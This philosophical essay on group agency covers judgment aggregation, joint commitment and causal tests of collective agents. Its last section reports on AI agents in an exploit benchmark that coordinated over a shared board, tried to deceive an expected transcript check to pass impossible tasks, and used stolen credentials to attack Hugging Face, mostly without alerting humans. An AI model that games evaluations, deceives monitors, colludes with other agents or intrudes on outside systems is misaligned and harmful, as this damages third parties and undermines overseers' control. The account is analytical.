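| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

A panel of judges can reach inconsistent answers by majority vote even when each judge's own answers are consistent. In a contract case, most judges may think there was a contract and most may think there was a breach, which together make the defendant liable, yet most may think he is not liable. Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that reasons from premises to a conclusion. Full commitment to the common goal does not prevent it, since the judges in this example all want only the right answer.

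### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that other voting rules have the same problem. They considered every procedure that turns members' judgments into judgments of the group, and set four conditions:

- The procedure works whatever the members think, as long as each member's own judgments are rational (universal domain).
- The result stays the same if members swap their judgments with each other, so nobody's opinion has extra weight (anonymity).
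- The group's answer on each proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity).
- The group's judgments are rational. For every proposition, the group accepts either it or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows from what it already accepts.

No procedure meets all four conditions if a group of two or more members must judge two separate propositions, as well as the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim.

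The three judges show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of judges who accept a proposition can matter. "There was a contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two supporters, so the panel must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it must accept that the defendant is liable while rejecting the contract that liability requires. The argument holds however many votes are needed.

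### Deciding on the premises

List and Pettit describe four workable ways for a group to avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. One is to give a single member the final say, which gives up anonymity. Another is to require a large majority and leave some questions undecided. With three questions, a threshold of more than two-thirds rules out contradictions. On a panel of three, however, that means unanimity, so the judges in the table would decide nothing.

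Discussion might also bring the members' views closer together. If an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who answer yes are all on one side of those who answer no, the majority always agrees with the member in the middle. That member's views are consistent, so the group's are too. But discussion won't necessarily make such a line possible.

The remaining option is to give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. The panel then finds by majority that there was a contract and that there was a breach, so it holds the defendant liable, even though two of the three judges think this verdict is wrong.

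Sometimes every member rejects the result. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can afford the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the sacrifice. Yet each premise has majority support, so a group that decides by voting on the premises must make the sacrifice.

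Members also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. If a judge is more confident that the defendant is not liable than of any claim about the contract, the judge could reason backwards and conclude that one of the premises is false.

The judges can use their shared goal to compare voting procedures, but which procedure is better depends on how often defendants are liable and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of being right on each premise, independently of the others. If the defendant is liable, voting on the premises gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, while voting directly on liability does so only 70% of the time. If there was a contract but no breach, direct voting does slightly better, at 93% against 91%.

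### Whether the group is an agent in its own right

List and Pettit use this gap between a group and its members to argue, in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), that members' judgments must determine the group's, but not one proposition at a time. Suppose Judge B had voted like Judge C, denying the contract and accepting the breach. The vote on liability would still be two to one against, but the panel would now find that there was no contract and clear the defendant. So the judges' opinions on liability are not enough to determine the panel's, because their opinions on the other questions matter too.

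The gap matters more when a group acts over a long period. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending. It has to respect its earlier decisions or revise them, even if its members would ignore them in a simple vote. A party that does this forms its views partly from its own record, much as a person does.

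List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that if the best explanations of a group's behaviour have to treat it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one. Economists, for example, explain firms as agents pursuing profit, and international relations scholars explain states similarly. For List, an agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. If explaining a group as an agent succeeds, he counts that as evidence of agency rather than its definition, whereas Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use a behavioural test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

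In *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012), Sylvan rejects the step from the voting results to group agency. He argues that the fact that a group holds beliefs few of its members share does not show that facts about the group are hard to reduce to facts about its members. On the panel, for example, anyone who has the three ballots and knows the rule can work out the verdict. List does not deny that the members' attitudes determine the group's, but he argues that the two can still be hard to match issue by issue.

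I think Sylvan's objection succeeds against the theorem taken alone. The theorem shows that a rational group may have to hold views its members reject, but a mechanical voting rule can produce such views too. The case for agency depends more on whether treating the group as an agent explains what a description of its members would miss. It plausibly does for a party with a long record to defend, but this is much less plausible for a panel that meets once and dissolves.

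Treating the votes as the group's evidence is also a problem, because members may not vote as they believe. Judge B thinks there was a contract but that the defendant is not liable. If B votes that there was no contract, the panel will clear the defendant. The verdict then depends more on B's tactics than on any reasoning by the panel.

Full commitment to a correct verdict does not remove this incentive, since B believes that clearing the defendant is correct. B could treat the other judges' opinions as evidence of a mistake, but that can also be a reason to vote insincerely. Suppose three judges must answer a yes-or-no question, where both answers are equally likely to be correct and the panel answers yes only if all three vote yes. Each judge has private evidence that points to the correct answer 70% of the time. If one judge's evidence points to no, her vote matters only when the other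 two vote yes. If they follow their evidence, two of the three pieces of evidence then favour yes. Yes is therefore 70% likely to be correct, and she should vote for it despite her own evidence.

Bozbay, Dietrich and Peters (2014), in *Judgment aggregation in search for the truth*, studied voters who all want the group to reach true judgments but have different private information. They looked for voting rules that make full use of that information. In some cases, but not all, the best rule is to accept a proposition when the share of yes votes passes a fixed threshold. So even members who agree completely about the aim need a procedure suited to what each of them knows.

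On List and Pettit's account, full commitment is neither necessary nor sufficient for group agency. The three judges are fully committed, but if they vote on every question separately, the panel contradicts itself. List also allows that members of a group agent may disagree deeply about its aims and struggle for control of it, as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain what it does.

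### Gilbert's joint commitment and Bratman's interlocking intentions

Two other accounts start from the members' attitudes to each other instead of the group's decision procedure. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people become a "plural subject" when they jointly commit to pursuing a goal or holding a view as a body. Each openly expresses readiness to commit, all of them know this, and none of them can cancel the commitment alone.

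Such a commitment could give dissenting members a reason to uphold the result, which List and Pettit's procedure needs. If the judges jointly commit to the panel's verdict, Judge B would wrong the others by announcing a different one in the panel's name, though B can still think the verdict is mistaken.

A joint commitment binds reluctant members too, so a group can have one even if some members are not fully committed to the goal. Full commitment to the same goal also does not by itself create a joint commitment. Three lawyers in different cities, for example, might each want nothing more than to see the same prisoner freed, without having agreed to work for it together.

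Michael Bratman explains acting together in terms of what each individual intends. On his account, the judges decide the case together if each intends that they do so, intends this to come about partly through the others' intentions (so that their intentions interlock), and adjusts her own plans to fit theirs. All of this must also be common knowledge among them. The account doesn't require a group mind or the special "we" of team reasoning.

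Full commitment to a common goal is not necessary for a group to act together. One judge may take part for the salary and another out of a love of justice, and both may have limits to what they would give up. Full commitment is not sufficient either. Two rescuers who want only to find a lost child may search the same valley all night, each unaware of the other, so that they have the same goal but no intentions about each other.

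For List, a group that meets Gilbert's or Bratman's conditions might still not be an agent. He cites both philosophers on joint action, which he thinks can help a group agent function but is not enough to create one. When workers strike or villagers build something together, he says, the individuals are still the agents.

### From committees to groups of AI agents

List regards a group agent as a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of electronics. He is mainly interested in what the comparison shows about responsibility. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks such gaps in responsibility are a reason to consider holding the company itself responsible,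 and that autonomous AI systems may create similar gaps.

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its developers have built it to act as a moral agent or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be a moral agent is too demanding, given the technical challenges and the other ways to check a system's quality.

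List also notes that members' attitudes determine a group's attitudes, whereas an AI system's designers only influence what it does. In a group of AI agents, the designers would influence the members, and the members' outputs would determine the group's. The theorem would apply to such a group as it does to judges. Three copies of one model that read the same case file and use no randomness would cast identical votes, so the dilemma could not arise. The dilemma could arise if each copy read a different part of the file.

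Genewein, Franklin and colleagues apply the idea of group agency to much larger collectives in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. They use "AGI" for a system about as capable as a typical person, and "ASI" for one that outperforms even large groups of experts at virtually everything. In one of their four possible routes from AGI to ASI, many AGI agents form a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation. Citing List and Pettit, they suggest that such a group could have beliefs and goals distinct from those of its members. They also expect that by dividing up the work, it could solve problems that no single member could.

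The members might not share a goal. In one version, agents respond to prices and local incentives, and the intelligence belongs to the market as a whole. In another, a central agent directs a collective that may consist of copies of one system. Because AI agents can exchange information quickly, an AGI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee and need fewer layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues leave open which arrangement would work better, and whether a group of near-identical language models would gain much beyond the speed of working in parallel.

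Their glossary defines group agency as the emergence of a "super-agent" from the orchestrated or self-organised interaction of many agents. This is looser than List's account, on which coordination alone does not make a group an agent. A market of AI agents could solve very hard problems without any view or aim of its own, so evidence that a collective is highly capable would not settle whether it is one agent.

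## Systems that act as one although their parts want different things

People often predict what a company or country will do as if it were one person with one aim, even though its members want many different things. Jørgensen and colleagues turn this habit into a test. They count a group as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does, including how it responds when someone changes its circumstances. A group can pass even if none of its members has the goal it appears to pursue, and a goal shared by every member doesn't guarantee that it will pass.

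### The intentional stance

The test builds on three ways of predicting a system's behaviour described by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The physical stance relies on what the system is made of, and the design stance on what its maker built it to do. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. In a passage quoted in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Dennett says to work out what the agent ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, then what it ought to want, and to predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone playing chess against a computer does this, because tracing the program's calculations would take far too long.

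In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), Dennett counts any system that people can predict and explain using the intentional stance as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that this makes whether something is an intentional system a practical question. A computer qualifies if the stance usefully predicts what it does, whether or not it really has beliefs.

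If a system counts as an agent whenever we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants something, a group can qualify without anyone having to find a group mind inside it. But so can almost anything else, because we can predict a falling rock by supposing that it wants to reach the ground. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by defining agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe because it happens to fit would not change shape if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a new price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

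### Replacing several agents with one

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their definition with a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse chooses left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left.

A causal model of this situation has variables for what happens on one occasion, such as the mouse's choice and where it ends up. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The slipperiness of the ice is part of one mechanism, and the mouse's policy is another. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time and the mouse learns this, its policy changes too. This response to a change in another mechanism identifies the mouse as an agent.

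Jørgensen and colleagues start with a detailed model of this kind, which may contain several agents, each making a best response to the others. They then build a simpler model with fewer variables, in which one agent can stand in for several. The simpler model is valid if changing the detailed model and then simplifying the outcome always gives the same result as simplifying the change and then making it in the simpler model.

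A wage bill works this way. If a shop raises three workers' pay, its owner can recalculate everyone's wages and add them up, or add the total rise to the old bill. Both methods give the same figure, so the owner can use the bill without keeping track of each worker. The general condition is

*P*(τ(*V*) | *S*(*M*; *y*)) = *P*(*V*′ | *S*(*M*′; ω(*y*)))

where:

- *M* is the detailed model and *M*′ the simple one.
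- *V* and *V*′ are the variables in each model.
- *y* is an intervention, meaning a change that someone makes to one or more mechanisms in the detailed model.
- ω translates that intervention into one on the simple model.
- τ translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones.
- *S* gives the equilibria that result from an intervention, in which every agent is responding rationally to everything else.
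- *P* gives the probabilities of the variables' values in each equilibrium.

The two sides must agree for every intervention that ω covers, and when nobody intervenes. If the simple model meets this condition and has a single rational agent in place of the group, Jørgensen and colleagues treat the group as a collective agent.

### An actor and a critic

Many AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. In an actor-critic system, one part, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward, while the critic is trained to predict the reward that follows as closely as possible.

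In an actor-critic system, the actor is scored on how high the critic's reward predictions are, even if they are false. The critic is scored on the accuracy of those predictions, so it can do well when rewards are low. Although neither part aims for the true reward, together they behave as if they were pursuing it.

Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a short route, which has a 30% chance of getting it there on time, and a long route, which has an 80% chance. It receives a reward of 1 for 90% of on-time arrivals and 10% of late ones. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for the short route and 0.74 for the long one, so the actor takes the long route. The table adds two interventions. In one, roadworks reduce the long route's chance of arriving on time to 20%. In the other, the routes stay the same, but the robot is rewarded for 90% of late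 arrivals and 10% of on-time ones.

| Situation | Predicted reward, short route | Predicted reward, long route | Actor's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original | 0.34 | 0.74 | Long |
| Roadworks on the long route | 0.34 | 0.26 | Short |
| Late arrivals rewarded | 0.66 | 0.26 | Short |

A single agent seeking the true reward would make the same choice in all three situations. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds in their model whatever the actions lead to and whatever earns a reward. The actor and critic therefore count as one agent with a goal that neither has alone, whether or not the two programs have a common origin.

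This result solves a problem with a way of checking for incentives. To see whether an AI system has a reason to influence something, researchers sometimes draw a causal diagram and check whether that thing lies on a path from an agent's decision to its payoff. The actor's path runs from the chosen route to the critic's prediction for that route, and the critic's path runs from the prediction to the prediction error. Punctuality lies on neither path, so the check wrongly suggests that the system isn't trying to influence it. In the one-agent model, the path runs from the route through punctuality to the reward. Kenton and colleagues had already proposed this coarser model, and Jørgensen and colleagues show why it is valid.

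The result depends on the critic staying accurate. If someone freezes the critic's predictions before the roadworks begin, the actor will keep taking the long route, even though the short one now earns more. The one-agent model cannot represent this intervention because it has no critic.

The model also assumes that the critic predicts both routes correctly, although the critic's payoff depends only on its prediction for the route taken. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.34 for the short route but wrongly predicts 0 for the long one. The actor then takes the short route, and the mistake does not lower the critic's payoff. Each part is making a best response, but the pair gets less than half the reward it could.

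### Two agents with one goal that fail the test

Agents that share a goal can get stuck in the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues consider a version of Hi-Lo in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If each agent makes a best response to the other, the detailed model has two equilibria, one where both choose 1 and one where both choose 0. The simple model has only one, because a single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both. The condition therefore fails, so the pair is not a collective agent, even though both agents are fully committed to the same goal.

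The result changes if each agent chooses as if it were moving first and the other would then adapt. Both then choose 1, as the single agent would, and the pair passes. This reasoning would not help in the two-button game, because one agent might press left and the other right, each expecting the other to follow.

Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents has the opposite problem. It assigns decisions to the same agent if they serve the same utility function. They tried it on a game in which a human and a robot share a goal, but only the human knows the goal and the robot has to infer it from the human's actions. The method merged the two into one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it. Their method in effect treats full commitment to a common goal as enough to make many agents one.

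### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested their approach on larger groups with conflicting preferences. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, each country voting on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the total for all five. The first two terms mean that some pollution benefits the citizen but too much does not, and the last is the harm from global pollution. The weights *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen, so citizens of the same country want different levels. The interventions reduce *a* for some or all citizens, as a tax or a publicity campaign might.

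The simple model replaces each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility function has the same form. A neural network learned to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the five countries' preferences. It trained on 1,000 interventions, and Jørgensen and colleagues then measured how well the simple model predicted pollution after 500 new ones. As a baseline, they used a forecast that ignored the interventions. They compared three voting rules:

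- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG).** Citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly.
- **Median voting.** The country adopts the median of the levels its citizens vote for.
- **Random dictator.** The country picks a citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

| Voting rule | Error of one-agent model | Error of baseline | Change in error |
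|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries.

The VCG result confirms that each country has an exact utility function of its own. This was certain in advance, because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives another function of the same form, in which *a*, *b* and *d* are each the total of the citizens' values. The remaining error comes from estimating that function imperfectly.

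Median voting is a more informative case, because its outcomes need not fit a function of this form. But the good fit may partly reflect the simulated population. The citizens' weights are spread evenly over fairly narrow ranges, so the median citizen is probably close to the average one. A country divided into two hostile camps might be harder to model as one agent.

The random dictator result does not show that the countries were disunited, because after each draw a country acts exactly as one agent would, namely the citizen drawn. The model fails because the next draw may produce someone with different preferences, so no fixed utility function predicts the outcomes well. Even the baseline error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, which suggests that much of the error comes from the randomness of the draw.

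Under VCG and median voting, countries behave much like single agents although their citizens aren't committed to a common goal. The voting rule produces the unity that full commitment was supposed to produce. Under VCG, the country maximises a total that no citizen need care about, and citizens report honestly because of payments rather than loyalty. These results come from a simulation whose citizens play their equilibrium strategies perfectly, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

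### When the parts cannot form an agent

If any utility function is allowed, everything counts as an agent. For example, if a system is described as valuing every outcome equally, anything it does is a best response, so its behaviour can never contradict the description. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this is only because the description predicts nothing. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

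They prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent in the simple model if three conditions hold:

1. The parts that make up the group have independent mechanisms, meaning that each part's rule stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
2. The simple model is a valid simplification, and some intervention on the detailed model corresponds to every possible setting of each of its mechanisms.
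3. The simplification keeps distinct any differences in the information that the group's decision depends on.

Traffic lights on fixed timers meet the first condition. Even if a hundred of them produce a perfect wave of green lights, they will keep producing it after the road closes. Selfish traders do not meet it, because they change their behaviour when prices or competitors change. So parts can pursue their own interests without having independent mechanisms.

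The third condition keeps a system from seeming to adapt when it hasn't. Suppose a sprinkler always runs on hot, dry days and never on hot, humid ones, but the simple model includes only whether a day is hot. If the climate becomes more humid, the sprinkler will run on fewer hot days and seem to have changed its rule, although it still follows the same one.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. The method could fail if the debaters were really working together. Whether the proposition applies to them may depend on whether one includes their training. Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. The thermostat will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, they note, but its designers would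 have built a different one had they known. They say much the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. If the debaters' policies are frozen after training, their mechanisms are independent from then on, but the first condition no longer holds if one includes the training, in which they may have adapted to each other.

Non-triviality is also a weak requirement. A faulty lamp whose flickering varies with the humidity meets it, because its behaviour changes and a constant utility function makes every flicker a best response. A useful test must therefore restrict the utility functions it allows. The pollution simulation does this by fixing the formula. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, mention other approaches, such as preferring simpler goals, but consider the choice among them a further assumption that the behaviour does not settle.

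### How much depends on the description

Abel and colleagues argue that whether something is an agent always depends on a frame of reference. An observer has to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, whether the system is the source of its own actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A person holding a stick, for example, can be one system or two. Kenton and colleagues likewise accept that their method's results can depend on which variables the model includes. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the results can differ even for the same causal structure, because the method finds an agent if the model lists mechanisms as separate variables and none if it doesn't. Jørgensen and colleagues' test also relies on mechanism variables, so it is open to a similar worry.

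How we describe an ant colony can matter. An economist can treat it as a market with pheromone trails as prices, a biologist as one organism, and a cognitive scientist as a computation that stores memories in its trails and directs attention by sending workers to particular places. All three can predict that the ants will eventually switch to the new site if someone moves the food.

The descriptions differ in what they can predict about other interventions. If someone wipes away a trail, the market model predicts that fewer ants will follow that route, and the computational model predicts that the colony will lose a memory. A one-organism model that includes only food and foraging has no trail to remove, just as the one-agent model of the delivery robot has no critic to freeze. A single utility function may also hide a conflict between the queen and her workers over how many males the colony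 raises. The colony can therefore be treated as one agent for some purposes but not for others.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but worth taking seriously because they help to describe real forces. On this view, a colony's goal can be real in the same sense if attributing it to the colony makes the colony's behaviour much easier to predict. Some critics conclude instead that agency exists only in the observer's mind, since the ants do the same thing whatever anyone calls them. Dennett disagrees because, although people choose which stance to take, their choice does not determine how well it predicts.

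A group may still not be an agent even if a one-agent model predicts its behaviour well. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that rational, goal-directed behaviour is all there is to agency, and List and Pettit also require a group to form its own judgments. Suppose one of the 412 citizens of the largest simulated country ruled it for life. A one-agent model with the ruler's utility function would fit the country perfectly, even if the other 411 objected. The test would treat the country as a collective agent, though it seems more accurate to say that the ruler is the agent and the rest have no say.

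## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

The simulated countries acted together because Jørgensen and colleagues gave them voting rules. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents began working together even though OpenAI, which was running them, had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gave an outside account the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI working with the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. OpenAI chose the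 dates they examined and could remove confidential details.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents were accidentally given an impossible task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with some safeguards switched off. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

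On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a service that supplied software to all the agents, and asked for ideas. Within hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI's agents had built such a board before. In May, an agent in a training run used the same service to ask for a missing file, and others began leaving notes of their own. OpenAI wiped the service in early July. But the internal research model had trained while agents were using the earlier board, so its copies may already have learned that other agents could be useful.

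Within hours, agents on the new board knew how to work out any task's flag without breaking into the target. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so the agents could have submitted it and passed. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to deceive the transcript check they expected.

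On 10 July, one of the agents found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. The next day it got hold of internal files, and hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board took part, some only briefly. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest a day later, and OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own tests until 20 July.

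### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

An early account in Fortune (2026) described the agents as looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining during the busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
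|---|---:|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment or a share of the work | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents or the group | 21 |

About 60 agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or records of other attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. The two motives also overlap, since a record of another agent's attempt might reveal a solution or how the scorer had judged that attempt. Many agents were already confident that their task had no proper solution, which made answers less useful to them.

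Only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Most seem to have joined because they hoped to find something that would help them pass.

### Separate goals that favoured cooperation

Each agent started with a goal close to "that I pass my task". This goal is self-referring, like the goal "that I keep running" of the two programs beside the reservoir. But those programs competed for electricity, whereas one ExploitGym agent could pass its task without making it harder for another to pass. A general way of fooling the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so even selfish agents had a reason to look for one together.

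Selfish agents would also have had a reason to let others do the work, but Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents doing this. Most shared their discoveries freely, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending, when they could expect nothing in return.

Some agents took risks for the others. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished, so no agent could watch it run. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a script that would report to the board once the scorer started. Several agents tried this, though they would never see the report and a fault in the script could make the agent fail. In other experiments, an agent tried to disable its own target program in the hope that an easier version would replace it, knowing that it would almost certainly fail its task if none did. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer, and one coordinator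 told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath".

The agents' sacrifices don't prove that they were fully committed to the group, because many had little to lose. Suppose an agent values its own pass at 1 and another agent's pass at *w*. Running an experiment would end the agent's own run but has a 5% chance of enabling 100 others to pass, so the expected benefit is 5*w*. A poisoned agent with a 2% chance of passing should volunteer if *w* is above 0.004, while an agent with a 90% chance should volunteer only if *w* is above 0.18. This is Hamilton's rule with *w* in place of relatedness, *r*. A fully committed agent, with a *w* of 1, would volunteer in either case, but a poisoned agent's sacrifice shows only that it gave the others some weight.

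The agents' reasoning often followed this pattern. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to give up its chance of passing, but it was already poisoned and eventually wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Near the end of its run, 49903 had prepared a more ambitious version of the experiment. It estimated that the experiment had perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task and less than a 5% chance of helping, and it removed its script. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote does not mention other agents. If success would have let even ten others pass, a 5% chance of success would have meant an expected gain of 0.5 passes, compared with an expected loss of 0.2 from a 20% risk to its own task. On those figures, a fully committed agent would have gone ahead.

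### Assignments, shared rules and refusals

The agent that started the board met another with the same task and a much larger budget. It gave its notes to this second agent, which became a major organiser. While active, the second agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and many recipients passed on parts of their work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. In the attack on Hugging Face, which the second agent did not lead, other coordinators emerged and divided the work.

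The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or VETO to block a proposal. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It recalled how another agent had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

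Some practices outlasted the agents that started them. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who wrote them. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures. A later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice.

But agents also broke the rules. One announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. Another posted a HOLD and then found that someone had overwritten the shared work anyway. A small fraction of the agents stayed focused on their own tasks.

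Outright refusals were rare. One agent recognised the activity against Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to restart or delete the company's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the third complied. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

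### Goals acquired from the group

Neither a common goal nor separate goals fully explain why agents accepted assignments. ExploitGym's instructions did not ask them to help each other. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may have taken messages on the board for instructions, and one researcher told Wijk's group that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If so, an agent could acquire a new goal by reading a request.

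The essayist Venkatesh Rao recounts an example from OpenAI's report. An agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would cause harm outside its assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, though nothing else had changed.

Promises made on the board could also influence agents. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment that would probably end its chance of passing, reasoning that "We should obey collective". It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to "honor" its commitment, and KAM1196A concluded that fairness required it to go ahead. This resembles Gilbert's joint commitment, which no member can cancel alone, though a fully committed agent would not have needed the reminder.

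The evidence best fits a mixture of all three kinds of goal. Most agents kept their separate goals of passing. Many also gave some weight to other agents' success, and some adopted tasks the group assigned them. None of this requires every agent to put a shared goal above its own task.

### Grinbaum on the collective and its members

Grinbaum (2026) argues in *The Hermon Moment* that the agents created a social order that then constrained them. An agent follows a convention because others do, which strengthens the convention. Later agents find it already in place and treat it as a reason to act. Grinbaum calls the resulting collective "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board the agents used. He points out that the Board contained different roles and continued as individual agents came and went.

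Grinbaum's title refers to an ancient Jewish story about two hundred angels who plan to take human wives. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave him to take the punishment alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum says nothing in the records resembles such an oath. He uses "Hermon moment" to mean people's later habit of describing a group that formed gradually as though it had formed at one moment.

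Grinbaum compares the Board to queues and markets, which people create by their actions and then have to adapt to. He does not claim that it meets philosophers' conditions for a group agent. Its membership kept changing, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions.

The handovers, vetoes and promises support this modest claim, but they do not show that the Board formed its own judgments, which List and Pettit require of a group agent. Most agents on the board seem to have believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, but no procedure combined their opinions into a group judgment.

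### Rao on stories that outrun the evidence

In an essay written with AI assistance, Rao warns that an apt comparison can make people see things for which they have no evidence. He calls this the Mitty effect, after James Thurber's daydreamer, who turns ordinary events into heroic adventures. One comparison he criticizes is by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who likened the agent that founded the board to Philip of Macedon and its successor to Alexander the Great. One agent did hand its work to another, but the comparison also suggests ambition and loyalty, which a handover does not establish.

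Rao would accept the statement that an agent used its remaining budget for an experiment that could help only others. He thinks the phrase "sacrificed itself for its comrades" adds feelings and relationships that nobody has observed. Words such as "collective" and "peer" may still have helped the agents divide their work, whether or not the words described anything like human solidarity.

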